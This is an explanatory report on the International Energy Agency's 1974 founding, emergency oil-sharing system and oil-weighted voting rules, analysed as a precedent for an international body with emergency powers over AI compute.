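# The International Energy Agency's oil-weighted votes and emergency powers over AI compute

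## The International Energy Agency and the 1974 oil emergency plan

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris through which 32 states prepare for interruptions in their oil supply. Sixteen industrial countries founded it in November 1974, a year after Arab oil producers had cut their output and imposed an embargo on several Western states. In the founding treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program (the Agreement), they promised to hold reserves, to use less oil in a severe shortage and to share what remained. They also departed from the custom of one vote per state. In the Governing Board, the IEA's deciding body, each member has some votes for being a member and more that reflect its oil consumption.

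Researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar design problem. Training and running advanced AI systems takes large amounts of computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, and a few countries hold most of it. The founders of an international agency that could restrict or reallocate compute in an emergency would have to decide who may declare the emergency and how much more voting power the countries with the most chips should have. The IEA's founders decided both matters for oil, and governments have had half a century to see how their rules work.

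### The embargo and the plan nobody used

For much of the 1960s the industrial countries bought cheap oil, and producers in the United States and elsewhere could pump more if supplies ran short. Richard Scott (1994), in *The History of the International Energy Agency*, describes how this spare capacity disappeared as demand climbed and low prices discouraged investment in American wells, and how by the early 1970s most of the extra oil had to come from the Middle East. Scott worked on the 1974 negotiations and then served for years as the agency's chief legal counsel, so he writes as a sympathetic insider.

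In October 1973, during the Middle East war, a group of Arab producers began to cut oil production to try to change Western policy towards Israel. Their production fell from about 20.8 million barrels a day to about 15.8 million. Saudi Arabia and Libya stopped nearly all deliveries to the United States, and the embargo also covered Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa. Countries that the producers considered friendly still received their usual supplies. By 1 January 1974 the producers had raised the marker price of a barrel from $2.59 to $11.65.

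The importers already had an organisation that could have responded, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). This Paris body, which then had 24 members, was the main forum in which the rich market economies discussed economic policy. In 1972 the OECD Council, on which every member sits, had adopted an oil-sharing plan for its European members. Once ships and aircraft had their fuel, 90 per cent of the remaining oil would go to countries automatically, in proportion to their normal consumption. A committee would allocate the other 10 per cent by a two-thirds majority, taking serious economic difficulties into account.

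Only a unanimous Council could start the scheme, and no government formally proposed doing so. Europe's oil stocks stood at about seventy days' supply, below the recommended ninety, and governments did not co-ordinate how they used them. The Council made only two recommendations, on fuel for shipping and for civil aircraft. Otherwise the oil companies divided the available oil among their customers as best they could, with poor information and under political pressure from producers and consumers.

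Scott puts much of the blame on the unanimity rule. In a 1975 article that Scott quotes, Ulf Lantzke, the IEA's first Executive Director, called the lack of information the decisive element, though he also thought that governments had trusted the market too much to reach unanimity and had perhaps feared offending the exporters. Nobody put the scheme to a vote, so the events of 1973 do not show which of them was right. The IEA's founders addressed both problems. They arranged for oil companies to supply regular data and designed a trigger for emergency measures that did not require unanimous agreement.

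### From Washington to Paris

Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, made the first official proposal for a new body in a speech in London on 12 December 1973, during the crisis. He wanted Europe, North America and Japan to form an "Energy Action Group". Two months later, on 11–13 February 1974, ministers from thirteen consumer countries met at the Washington Energy Conference. The United States offered to share part of its own petroleum supply in an emergency or prolonged shortage, under an agreed formula. It was a large oil producer, so this offer gave countries with little or no oil a strong reason to join.

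France attended but did not support the conference's outcome. The other twelve countries continued in an Energy Co-ordinating Group in Brussels, where Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey joined them. From March to November 1974 the group, chaired for most of that time by the Belgian diplomat Etienne Davignon, drafted the Agreement and a decision by which the OECD Council would set up the agency.

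The negotiators needed two texts because they wanted the agency to be inside the OECD without being subject to it. The OECD could offer a staff, a building, legal status and good economic statistics from the first day. A free-standing club of oil consumers might also have looked like a challenge to the producers. But OECD bodies made decisions unanimously, and not every OECD country intended to join, so in an ordinary OECD committee outsiders could have blocked an emergency plan they did not belong to. The negotiators settled on an autonomous agency within the OECD, with its own treaty, its own voting rules and a staff answerable to its own governing bodies.

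The OECD Council still had to approve the plan. France could have blocked it with a single vote, and until shortly before the Council decided, nobody could be sure that it would not. Some in the OECD also tried to tie the agency more closely to the organisation, for instance by dropping the word "autonomous" or by placing the agency's staff under the authority of the OECD's Secretary-General. The future members made small concessions but refused the main ones. The plan survived because the OECD's founding convention lets a member abstain without blocking a decision, which then does not apply to that member. On 15 November 1974 the Council adopted the *Decision of the Council Establishing an International Energy Agency of the Organisation* (1974), with Finland, France and Greece abstaining. Three days later sixteen governments signed the Agreement in Paris. They applied it provisionally from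 that day, so the agency could start work long before national parliaments had finished ratifying it.

### Members then and now

The sixteen founders were the United States, Canada, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Denmark, Sweden, Ireland, Austria, Switzerland and Turkey. Eight OECD countries stayed out at first: Australia, Finland, France, Greece, Iceland, New Zealand, Norway and Portugal. Australia worried about its responsibility to supply petroleum products to nearby countries, New Zealand's government had not yet decided, and Finland wanted to take part only in some of the work. Norway, which had attended the Brussels talks, soon made a separate agreement with the agency, so the European Commission's *International Energy Agency* page counts it among the founders. According to the same page, Greece joined in 1976, New Zealand in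 1977, Australia in 1979 and Portugal in 1981. Finland and France did not join until 1992, and Iceland has never joined.

Later entrants brought the total to 32. In February 2026, after more than four years of technical reviews, the members' energy ministers unanimously invited Colombia to become the 33rd member (IEA, 2026). The members also agreed to let Brazil begin the process. At the same meeting, Executive Director Fatih Birol told reporters that India's full membership was "in its final stages", according to Hindustan Times' *India’s full membership in final stages*. India is currently an association member, a looser status for countries that co-operate with the agency from outside.

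The United States, the agency's largest member, has talked of leaving. Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, expressed dissatisfaction with the agency's attention to climate change before the February meeting. He raised the subject again in New York on 23 September 2026, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026). *Trump contro AIE, troppa attenzione al clima. Usa minacciano di uscire* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, quotes him as saying that the United States will either reform the agency or leave it, and that it strongly prefers reform. The United States provides about a quarter of the agency's funding. Wright's complaint concerns the agency's energy scenarios, not the oil emergency plan, but a withdrawal would also remove the largest oil consumer from the plan.

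He made the remark during an oil crisis. War with Iran had cut off the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil normally passes, and in March 2026 the IEA had coordinated the release of 400 million barrels from members' emergency stocks, according to Daily Sabah's *No going back 'to way it was before' Iran war's energy shock*. Coordinated stock releases are separate from the sharing system in the 1974 treaty.

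### The promises and the organs that carry them out

The Agreement's emergency oil-sharing system rests on three promises. Each member holds oil reserves that it can draw down to manage for a time without imports. Each member also prepares measures to cut its own consumption, which the Agreement calls demand restraint. When a shortage is deep enough, members share the available oil by a formula, so that a country under embargo receives supplies from countries that have more than their entitlement. The promises depend on one another, because few governments would agree to share with a country that had neither stored oil nor asked its drivers to use less.

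The IEA's Governing Board consists of energy ministers or their senior representatives from every member state. Ministers meet every two years to set the general direction, and senior officials meet at least once a quarter to make the working decisions. In an emergency, the Management Committee, which also has a representative of each member, checks the figures on the shortage and reports to the Board. It has little role in the agency's ordinary business, and the IEA's *Structure* page does not list it among the current standing groups and committees. The Standing Group on Emergency Questions, a body of national officials that meets several times a year, oversees preparations for an oil emergency and the members' joint response.

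The fourth organ is the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff under the Executive Director. In most international organisations the staff prepare papers and governments decide, but the agency's founders gave the staff the task of making the finding, the formal statement that oil supplies have fallen, or will fall, past a threshold in the treaty. Scott calls the Secretariat's powers unprecedented for an international body. With 1973 in mind, the founders reasoned that governments under pressure from oil producers might hesitate to declare an emergency, whereas officials who compare supply figures with a fixed threshold are making an administrative judgement. As a political safeguard, the Board can still intervene after the finding.

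Under Article 52 of the Agreement, the Board's decisions bind the members, but its recommendations do not. Article 4 of the OECD Council's own decision gives the Board the same power to bind. The OECD Council can also bind its members, but it normally needs all of them to agree, and a country that abstains is not bound. Many IEA decisions need only a majority, so a state may have to carry out a decision it voted against.

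The founders limited this power. Under Article 6 of the OECD Council's decision, the Board needs unanimity to add new measures of co-operation or to amend the programme, and it must take account of members' constitutional procedures. Majority votes therefore mostly apply commitments that each state accepted when it joined. The Council set no penalty for a government that ignores a binding decision, so compliance rests on treaty obligation and the expectation that other members will do their part.

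### Weighted voting

In an organisation with weighted voting, some states have more votes than others, according to a criterion such as money paid in, trade or consumption. The usual alternative is one vote for each state, with decisions made by majority or unanimity. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) that, of the organisations founded in the decades after the Second World War, about 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. These figures are only rough, because the note was based on some twenty hours of work and took much of its information from conversations with language models. The classification is also simplified, since many organisations use different rules for different matters.

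Weighted voting is the rarer form partly because of an old legal doctrine, the sovereign equality of states, under which a vote that counts for more than another looks like a breach of principle. Small states also object that a few large members could outvote them on matters that hurt them, and developing countries campaigned against weighted votes for this reason in the 1960s and 1970s. Large states, however, are reluctant to submit to a majority of small ones. Forethought cautiously suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, because the other members would not accept weighted votes.

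Weighted voting has worked best where an organisation has a narrow task and a criterion that everyone can measure. Commodity organisations adopted it after the First World War, with votes based on each country's imports or exports, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank adopted it in 1944. It suits an oil-sharing agency well because oil consumption is easy to measure and is a fair guide to what a country stands to lose in a shortage. The agency's first members were also mostly rich allies, among whom Forethought thinks weighted voting is feasible. Forethought was discussing a joint AI project, however, and concedes that weighted voting may be acceptable only where members put in substantial money.

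The IEA's founders wrote each state's votes into the treaty, but members seldom count them. Scott reports that the Board normally decides by consensus, even on budgets, and the agency still describes its practice this way. This makes the effect of the weights hard to observe, because governments may give way when they know they would lose a vote, or may simply agree most of the time. Stephen Zamora, a legal scholar whose 1980 survey Forethought draws on, found consensus strongest in organisations with weighted votes, and attributed this to their well-defined functions, objective criteria and competent staff. Scott claims only that the IEA's weighted majorities are "a discrete but valuable element of support" for the agency's aims.

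## How the votes are allotted and counted

The Governing Board normally works by consensus, but a government that holds out against the others has to consider what would happen if they voted. Article 61 of the treaty sets out which decisions need a majority and which need unanimity, and Article 62 lists each state's votes and the number needed to win. Both are in the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022), the consolidated text as amended on 20 February 2022, the day Lithuania joined.

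### The vote table

Every state has three general votes. Article 62 also divides 100 oil consumption votes among the members in whole numbers. A state's combined votes are the sum of the two. Where a row below lists several states, the figures are for each state.

| State | General votes | Oil consumption votes | Combined votes | Share of combined votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 42 | 45 | 23.7% |
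| Japan | 3 | 14 | 17 | 8.9% |
| Germany | 3 | 7 | 10 | 5.3% |
| France | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4.7% |
| Italy, United Kingdom | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4.2% |
| Canada | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3.7% |
| Mexico, Spain, Sweden | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.6% |
| Australia, Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.1% |
| Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, New Zealand, Portugal, Slovakia | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.6% |
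| All 30 states | 90 | 100 | 190 | 100% |

The general votes narrow the gap between large and small consumers a good deal. The United States has 42 per cent of the oil consumption votes but less than 24 per cent of the combined votes. Nine states have no oil consumption votes, yet they hold 27 combined votes between them, the same number as Japan and Germany together. The seven largest holders are the members of the Group of Seven (G7), the club of large rich democracies. They have 83 of the 100 oil consumption votes and 104 of the 190 combined votes.

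The voting weights delayed the treaty's full entry into force. Under Article 67, at least six states holding 60 per cent of the combined votes first had to notify their consent. Verdragenbank's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the dates. Ten states had notified by the end of 1975, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, but they did not hold 60 per cent of the votes without the United States, the largest consumer. The United States notified on 9 January 1976, and the treaty came into force ten days later, a date the United Nations treaty register also records.

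### Why Norway and Latvia are missing

The agency has 32 members, but the table lists only 30. Norway is missing because it never became a party to the treaty. In early 1975 it was about to become a long-term net exporter of oil, so the sharing formula could have required it to hand over oil on terms it did not control.

Norway instead signed a separate agreement with the agency on 7 February 1975, reproduced in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Overeenkomst inzake een Internationaal Energieprogramma*, 1975). In a serious shortage Norway contributes extra oil, from lower consumption at home and any spare production capacity, but does so "by decision of the Government". It must consult the agency about this contribution whenever the agency considers activation, which makes emergency measures binding. In the rest of the agency's work, such as collecting oil-market data and long-term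 energy co-operation, Norway has a member's rights and duties, and it pays towards the agency's costs as members do.

A month later the Board decided to treat Norway as if it were in the table with three general votes and no oil consumption votes for majority decisions under Chapters V to X of the treaty, which cover everything outside the emergency system. Norway may join other decisions or stay out of them, and those it stays out of do not bind it. It therefore has no vote on whether to start or stop oil sharing, and no automatic duty to share.

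The Board therefore uses two sets of vote totals. In the 2022 table, the totals for emergency decisions are 90 general votes and 190 combined votes. The totals for majority decisions under the later chapters are 93 and 193, according to Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake een Internationaal Energieprogramma* (2022), which contains the Board's decisions on each accession from Finland's to Lithuania's.

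The vote table omits Latvia because it predates Latvia's membership. Ministers unanimously invited Latvia to join in 2024, as the IEA (2024) announced, and Verdragenbank dates its membership of the treaty from 14 November 2024. The Latvian parliament's approving law, Saeima's *Par Nolīgumu par Starptautisko enerģētikas programmu*, refers to the treaty as amended in February 2022. Article 62 requires the Board to decide on any necessary change to the votes when a state joins. If the Board treated Latvia like Estonia and Lithuania, with three general votes and no oil votes, the emergency totals rose to 93 general and 193 combined votes, and a majority now takes 116 combined votes instead of 114. Colombia's accession would mean another revision.

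### Majority or unanimity

Many articles of the treaty set their own voting rule, and Article 61 covers decisions for which no other article sets one. Under Article 61, a majority is enough for recommendations, questions of procedure and the management of the programme, including applying provisions that already place specific obligations on members. All other decisions need unanimity, including any that would impose a new obligation on members.

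Members have already promised to share oil, so Article 6 allows the Board to set the practical procedures for sharing it by majority vote. In an emergency, Article 22 also allows the Board to activate measures that have no basis in the treaty, but only by unanimous vote.

The general rule and the specific ones together produce the following division. The emergency provisions come from Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022), a copy of the treaty on a Latvian legislation site.

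| Vote needed | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| Majority | Recommendations to members on reserves, demand restraint and oil sharing; practical procedures for sharing oil; activating emergency measures when the Secretariat has made no finding; reversing a decision not to activate them; the budget; rules of procedure; electing the Board's chairman; setting up new organs; delegating the Board's functions; admitting a member; ending the Agreement |
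| Special majority | Stopping, limiting or continuing emergency measures in the cases listed in Article 62; further measures once members have used up much of their reserves; the early decision to raise the reserve commitment from 60 to 90 days |
| Unanimity | New obligations; emergency measures outside the Agreement; amendments; changes to the votes or the voting thresholds; changes to the scale of budget contributions |

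Oddly, a majority can end the treaty after its first ten years but cannot amend it. A majority can also admit a new member, but each accession adds at least three general votes, and any change to the vote table needs unanimity. One opponent could therefore probably hold up an entrant that had majority support.

Members can also disagree about whether a decision applies an old obligation or creates a new one, and Article 61 does not name anyone to settle the dispute. The founders avoided some of these disputes by providing for heavier burdens in advance. Under Article 20, when members' obligations to draw on their reserves reach half of the reserves they must hold, the Board can raise the compulsory cut in consumption by special majority. A state facing the deeper cut could not insist on unanimity, because it agreed to this procedure when it joined.

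Under Article 62, unanimity requires the agreement of all states present and voting, and a state that abstains counts as not voting. A government that dislikes a proposal can therefore abstain without blocking it. Unlike in the OECD Council, abstaining does not exempt that government from the decision unless the Board provides otherwise.

Under Article 61, the Governing Board can exempt one or more states from a decision that needs unanimity, or make the decision binding only under certain conditions. A reluctant government can therefore offer to abstain in return for an exemption. Article 65 sets looser rules for "special activities", optional projects involving two or more members. States that do not want to join abstain and are not bound, and the participants can agree on their own voting rules.

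Under Article 19 of the treaty, the emergency measures specified in the Agreement take effect after a finding unless a special majority stops them. Under Article 21, a simple majority, as the treaty defines it, can activate them when the Secretariat has made no finding. Unanimity applies to measures that are not in the Agreement. According to the IEA's page on its structure, however, activating the specified measures requires unanimity. This may be a garbled version of Article 22, but the treaty is the binding text.

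### How states can win or block a majority

A proposal that needs a majority must win 60 per cent of all combined votes, which is 114 out of 190, and 50 per cent of the general votes cast. If every state votes, the second threshold is 45 general votes, or 15 states. A proposal can therefore pass with 15 states for it and 15 against if its supporters also have 114 combined votes.

The table below applies both tests to several coalitions, assuming that all 30 states vote.

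| States in favour | Number of states | Combined votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The G7 | 7 | 104 | Fails both tests |
| The nine largest holders | 9 | 114 | Fails on general votes |
| The nine largest holders and any six others | 15 | 132 or more | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 29 | 145 | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States, Japan and Germany | 27 | 118 | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States, Japan, Germany and Spain | 26 | 113 | Fails on combined votes |
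| The United States and the 20 states with one oil consumption vote or none | 21 | 116 | Passes |
| The 20 members that belong to the European Union | 20 | 89 | Fails on combined votes |
| The same 20, Japan and the United Kingdom | 22 | 114 | Passes |

The general votes matter most when a few large consumers agree. The G7 states and two of the three states with five votes (Mexico, Spain and Sweden) reach 114 combined votes but have only 27 general votes. They need another 18 general votes from six more states, which can be the six smallest consumers. Sixteen states voting against can defeat any proposal on the general votes alone, and the sixteen smallest holders have 55 combined votes, seven of which are oil consumption votes.

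Combined votes protect the large consumers from being outvoted by many small ones. To block a proposal on this test, opponents need 77 of the 190 votes, which leaves supporters with 113, one short of the 114 required. The United States has 45, so the other 29 states can outvote it with 31 votes to spare. Adding Japan and Germany brings the opposition to 72. Any fourth state with at least five votes, such as Spain in the table, then allows the four to block the other 26.

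Blocking a decision on combined votes takes at least four states, or at least ten if the United States is not among them. A coalition of 15 states can win if it includes the United States, but one without it needs at least 19, because the nine next-largest holders have only 74 votes between them.

The European Union's members often act together in other organisations. If they did so here, they could block any majority but would need 25 more votes to carry one. Japan and the United Kingdom together have exactly 25, so these 22 states could adopt a decision against the United States, but a single abstention among them would defeat it.

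Blocking a decision is slightly harder in ordinary business, where the Board also counts Norway's votes. A majority then takes 116 of 193 combined votes, so opponents need 78 to block it. The United States, Japan, Germany and Spain together have 77, so the first three would need Canada or one of the larger consumers in place of Spain. The same would be true of emergency decisions if Latvia, a new member, has three combined votes.

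Abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against a proposal on the 60 per cent test, which is measured against all combined votes. Each abstention lowers the number of votes needed to meet the 50 per cent test, which counts only general votes cast. If the nine largest holders vote for a proposal, nine states vote against and twelve abstain, the proposal passes with 27 of the 54 general votes cast and 114 combined votes. If every state voted, the nine would need the support of six more.

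A large consumer can make a majority decision harder to pass without voting against it. If the United States abstains, supporters need 114 of the 145 votes held by other members, the same as if it had voted no. A US abstention does not, however, block a proposal that requires unanimity.

### The special majorities

The treaty's two special majorities apply to a short list of decisions, mostly about stopping emergency measures or keeping them in place. For emergencies that affect the members as a group, the Board needs 114 combined votes and 68 general votes. Each state has three general votes, so reaching 68 takes at least 23 states.

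Any eight states can therefore prevent such a decision by voting against it or abstaining. Eight of the nine states without oil consumption votes could do so with only 24 of the 190 combined votes. The four-state block that can prevent an ordinary majority can also prevent this one. The United States and all 20 European Union members have 134 combined votes, but they could not reach this special majority by themselves because they are only 21 states.

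The other special majority applies when a single member, or a major region of one, is short of oil and the rest have to supply it. Combined votes don't count toward this majority, which requires 81 general votes, or 27 of the 30 states. The United States has the same three votes as Luxembourg, and any four states can prevent the decision. At each accession from Finland's to Lithuania's, the Board adjusted the threshold so that it stayed three states short of the full membership, as the decisions in Tractatenblad show. The share of states required has therefore risen from 18 of 21 to 27 of 30.

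A plausible reason for leaving oil consumption out of this vote is that weighted votes would make it easier for the largest consumers to avoid helping a member whose supply is cut off. The other members share the duty to supply that member in proportion to their consumption, so the largest consumers carry most of the burden. With equal votes and a threshold of 27, a country under embargo can keep the measures in force if just three other members vote with it.

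### A share of votes and a share of influence

A state's votes give it influence only when they can change a result, which depends on how many votes the other states have and how many a proposal needs. The shares in the last column of the vote table, such as 24 per cent for the United States and 1.6 per cent for Estonia, therefore do not by themselves measure influence.

Suppose three states have five, four and one votes, and a proposal needs six. The state with five votes can pass it with either of the others, but the other two have only five votes between them and cannot pass it alone. The state with four votes therefore has no more influence over the outcome than the state with one.

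The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts the coalitions that win with a given state and would lose without it, then divides that count by the sum of all the states' counts. In the example, the winning coalitions are the largest state with the middle one, the largest with the smallest, and all three together. The largest state is essential to all three and the others to one each, so the index is 60 per cent for the largest state and 20 per cent for each of the others, although the middle state has four times as many votes as the smallest.

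A state's power depends on the threshold as well as its votes. If a proposal needs seven votes instead of six, the two larger states must both agree and the smallest can never change the result, so the index is 50%, 50% and zero. If it needs all ten votes, each state has a veto and an index of one third. A state's weight is therefore irrelevant when the Agreement requires unanimity.

A second test based on the number of states also changes how power is distributed. If four states have six, two, one and one votes and the threshold is six, the largest state decides every vote alone, so its index is 100 per cent. If a rule like the IEA's also requires at least half the states to agree, the largest state needs any one of the other three as a partner. There are then seven winning coalitions. The largest state is essential in all of them, while each small state is essential only when it is the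 sole partner. The index is now 70 per cent for the largest state and 10 per cent for each of the others.

Both effects occur in the IEA. If the United States votes for a proposal, it needs 69 of the other states' 145 combined votes, or 48 per cent. If the United States votes against, it needs 114, or 79 per cent. When Japan switches from against to in favour, the share needed from the other states falls from 66 to 56 per cent, while the same switch by Estonia lowers it only from 61 to 59. The general votes favour small states, since Estonia counts as much as the United States towards the 15 states required. For decisions that need 27 states, every member's index is one thirtieth because all members' votes count equally.

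Published calculations of voting power deal mostly with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the development banks, and there appears to be none for the IEA's current table. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) gives Banzhaf indices, a measure of voting power, for the 191 countries on the IMF's Board of Governors, whose votes partly reflect their economic strength. It covers every threshold from 50 to 87 per cent. The gap between the countries' quotas, which largely determine their votes, and their voting power is smallest at 58 or 60 per cent.

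The IEA also uses 60 per cent, but the IMF result does not show that this is the best threshold for the IEA. The best threshold depends on how the votes are distributed, and the IEA has far fewer members than the IMF and a second test that the calculation leaves out. The two tests push the American index in opposite directions, so finding out whether it is above or below 24 per cent would take a separate calculation. The answer would differ for the special majorities.

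A calculation of this kind would also rest on a strong assumption, because the Banzhaf index gives every possible coalition equal weight. An alliance of the United States, Estonia and New Zealand against the rest of Europe counts as much as one between neighbours with the same import problems. In an agency of allies, some coalitions are far more likely than others. The index is most useful for judging the rules before anyone knows which states will disagree. For a particular dispute, a government would do better to count the votes of the states that might take its side.

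## Where the weights came from and how they change

The founders negotiated the original vote table in Brussels between March and November 1974. The communiqué from the Washington conference had given them little guidance on institutions, and no OECD body had ever used weighted votes. The current table derives from that original, which has changed several times, mostly because new members joined.

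### The bargain of 1974

The obvious alternative was the OECD's rule of one vote per state and unanimous decisions. The European oil-sharing plan of 1972 had departed from this rule only slightly. Its committee divided the last tenth of the oil by majority vote, but any country could ask for a review by the OECD Council, whose decisions had to be unanimous.

Scott's official history for the IEA gives two reasons why the founders rejected equal votes. Equal votes ignored how much more some countries had at stake in a decision about oil, and how much more some could do by themselves if there were no agency. A government with large resources of its own has less need of a joint plan and may not accept one that its smaller partners control.

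Votes based only on oil would also have let the United States veto every majority decision, because it had 48 of the 100 oil consumption votes in 1974 and a majority needed 60 per cent. One general vote for each of the sixteen founders would have left it with 42 per cent of the total, which was still enough for a veto. Two votes each would have narrowly removed the veto. The founders chose three, which reduced the American share to about 34 per cent. The general votes therefore protected the other large consumers as well as the small states.

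This is the first table, from the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* as signed in 1974. Where a row lists several states, each state has the figures shown.

| State | General votes | Oil consumption votes | Combined votes | Share of combined votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 48 | 51 | 34.5% |
| Japan | 3 | 15 | 18 | 12.2% |
| Germany | 3 | 8 | 11 | 7.4% |
| Italy, United Kingdom | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6.1% |
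| Canada | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5.4% |
| Belgium, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.4% |
| Austria, Denmark, Switzerland, Turkey | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.7% |
| Ireland, Luxembourg | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.0% |
| All 16 states | 48 | 100 | 148 | 100% |

Scott reports that the founders set the thresholds partly so that neither the United States nor the members of the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, could pass or block a majority decision alone. The vote counts fit this account. Eight of the nine Community members had joined the agency, all except France, and they had 49 combined votes against 51 for the United States. A majority took 89 votes, so opponents needed 60 to block one, and each side was about ten votes short of that.

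The same figures suggest what each group of states gained from the arrangement, but they do not prove that its negotiators asked for it. The United States could lose a vote only if almost all the other states opposed it, because those fifteen had 97 votes and needed 89. It could block a decision with the support of Japan, Germany, Italy or the United Kingdom alone, so each of those four importers could decide a dispute between the United States and the rest.

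The ten smallest consumers had only 12 oil consumption votes between them. But a majority also needed half of the general votes cast, so any nine states could defeat a proposal that all the large consumers supported. Small states also kept an equal say on new obligations, which needed unanimity.

### Why oil consumption

The founders could have measured a country's interest in oil in other ways, and the choice mattered most to the United States. It was the largest oil consumer, but in 1973 it still produced well over half of the oil it used. If votes had followed net imports, Japan, which bought nearly all its oil abroad, would probably have come close to the American total. Canada, which exported about as much oil as it imported, would have had few votes or none.

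Votes based on production would have gone almost entirely to the United States and Canada, in an agency meant for countries that feared losing their imports. Votes based on budget contributions would have followed the OECD's scale for dividing its costs among members, which reflects the size of their economies, so a rich country that used little oil would have gained votes in decisions about a shortage that hardly affected it.

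Consumption also matched members' duties under the treaty. In an emergency, every member must cut its oil use by the same percentage, so the largest consumers give up the most barrels. When a single member is short of oil, the others share the duty to supply it in proportion to their consumption. Europe's 1972 plan had already used normal consumption to share out oil, so the measure was familiar.

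Basing votes on imports would also have made sense, since the treaty measures each member's oil reserves in days of net imports. Consumption was probably chosen because the United States was offering to share oil with countries that had little, and was unlikely to accept fewer votes because it produced its own. This is an inference from the countries' interests, but no other measure available in 1974 would have given both the United States and the importing countries a substantial share of the votes.

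### How the Secretariat calculates the votes

In the method Scott describes, the Secretariat takes each member's consumption of oil products in 1973, leaving out bunkers (fuel for international shipping and aviation). It converts the figures into percentages of the group's total and rounds them to whole numbers. If the rounded numbers do not add up to 100, it adds a vote to one country or takes one away, depending on how close each percentage was to the next whole number.

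If four countries consume 47.7, 29.7, 14.6 and 8.0 per cent of the group's oil, rounding gives 48, 30, 15 and 8, which adds up to 101. One country has to lose a vote, presumably the third, because it gained the most from rounding. The final votes are 48, 30, 14 and 8. A country with less than half a per cent normally has no votes.

When a state applies to join, the Executive Director reports its oil consumption to the Board, along with a recalculation of every member's votes. The Board changes the vote table in the same decision that invites the state.

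The founders based the voting weights on oil consumption in 1973 because it was the latest year with figures. Twenty years later the Secretariat was still using that year, even for new members. When France joined in 1992, it received six votes based on its 1973 consumption.

### What each accession changed

The table below shows the oil consumption votes at five dates. The 1992 figures come from Scott and the 2007 figures from the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* as amended that November. A dash means the state was not yet in the table.

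| State | 1974 | 1992 | 2007 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48 | 44 | 43 | 42 | 42 |
| Japan | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Germany | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| France | – | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Italy | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Canada | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spain, Sweden | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mexico | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
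| Austria, Denmark, Switzerland, Turkey | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia, Finland | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Czech Republic, South Korea | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poland | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Hungary | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| States in the table | 16 | 22 | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Combined votes | 148 | 166 | 178 | 187 | 190 |

The states missing from the table, such as Ireland, Greece and Estonia, have never had an oil consumption vote. Lithuania received none when it joined in 2022, and the other members' oil votes did not change.

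No member gained oil consumption votes between any two of these dates. If the Secretariat had updated the consumption figures, some members would almost certainly have gained votes as others lost them. The pattern fits continued use of the 1973 figures, under which existing members would only lose votes as new members took a share of the same 100.

A rough calculation supports this reading. States that joined after 1974 now have 13 of the 100 votes, which leaves 87 for the founders. Multiplying each founder's 1974 votes by 0.87 and rounding gives the exact 2022 figure for thirteen of the sixteen, including 42 for the United States and 7 for Germany. Japan has one vote more than this method gives, and Belgium and the Netherlands each have one fewer, but differences this small could be due to rounding.

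South Korea's single vote is separate evidence, because it makes sense only on the figures for 1973, when the country was much poorer. One vote normally corresponds to less than 1.5 per cent of the group's oil, but when South Korea joined in the early 2000s it was using more than two million barrels a day, over 4 per cent of the total. Hungary lost its only vote between 2007 and 2018, as Poland, Estonia and Mexico joined. Its 1973 share was probably so close to half a per cent that the larger group total pushed it below the threshold for a vote.

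General votes have changed the balance more than oil votes have. Each new state adds three general votes, and these have grown from 32 to 47 per cent of all combined votes, while the American share has fallen from 34.5 to 23.7 per cent. If the United States had kept all 48 of its oil consumption votes, its share would still have fallen to about 27 per cent. The United States needed one large partner to block a majority in 1974 and now needs three.

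### The yearly review

Article 62 of the treaty provides two ways to change the votes. Under paragraph 5, the Board must decide on any necessary change to the votes or the thresholds when a state joins or leaves. Under paragraph 6, it must review the votes every year and decide whether to change them because a member's share of oil consumption has changed "or for any other reason". Both kinds of change need unanimity. Paragraph 7 requires any change to follow the concepts underlying the original rules.

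By 1994, twenty years after the treaty was signed, the Board had not held an official yearly review of the voting weights. According to Scott, no member had asked for one. The Secretariat had occasionally recalculated the votes informally with newer figures and found no change large enough to justify a review. Scott also thought that members preferred to keep formal voting in the background, and that newer weights would not have altered any of the Board's decisions.

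The few recorded disagreements support him. In 1976 the Board adopted its emergency manual by majority, with Italy opposed and New Zealand reserving its position. In December 1993 Australia, Canada and New Zealand could not accept the 1994 budget. They had 15 combined votes and needed 68 to block it, and no plausible update to the weights would have given them the other 53.

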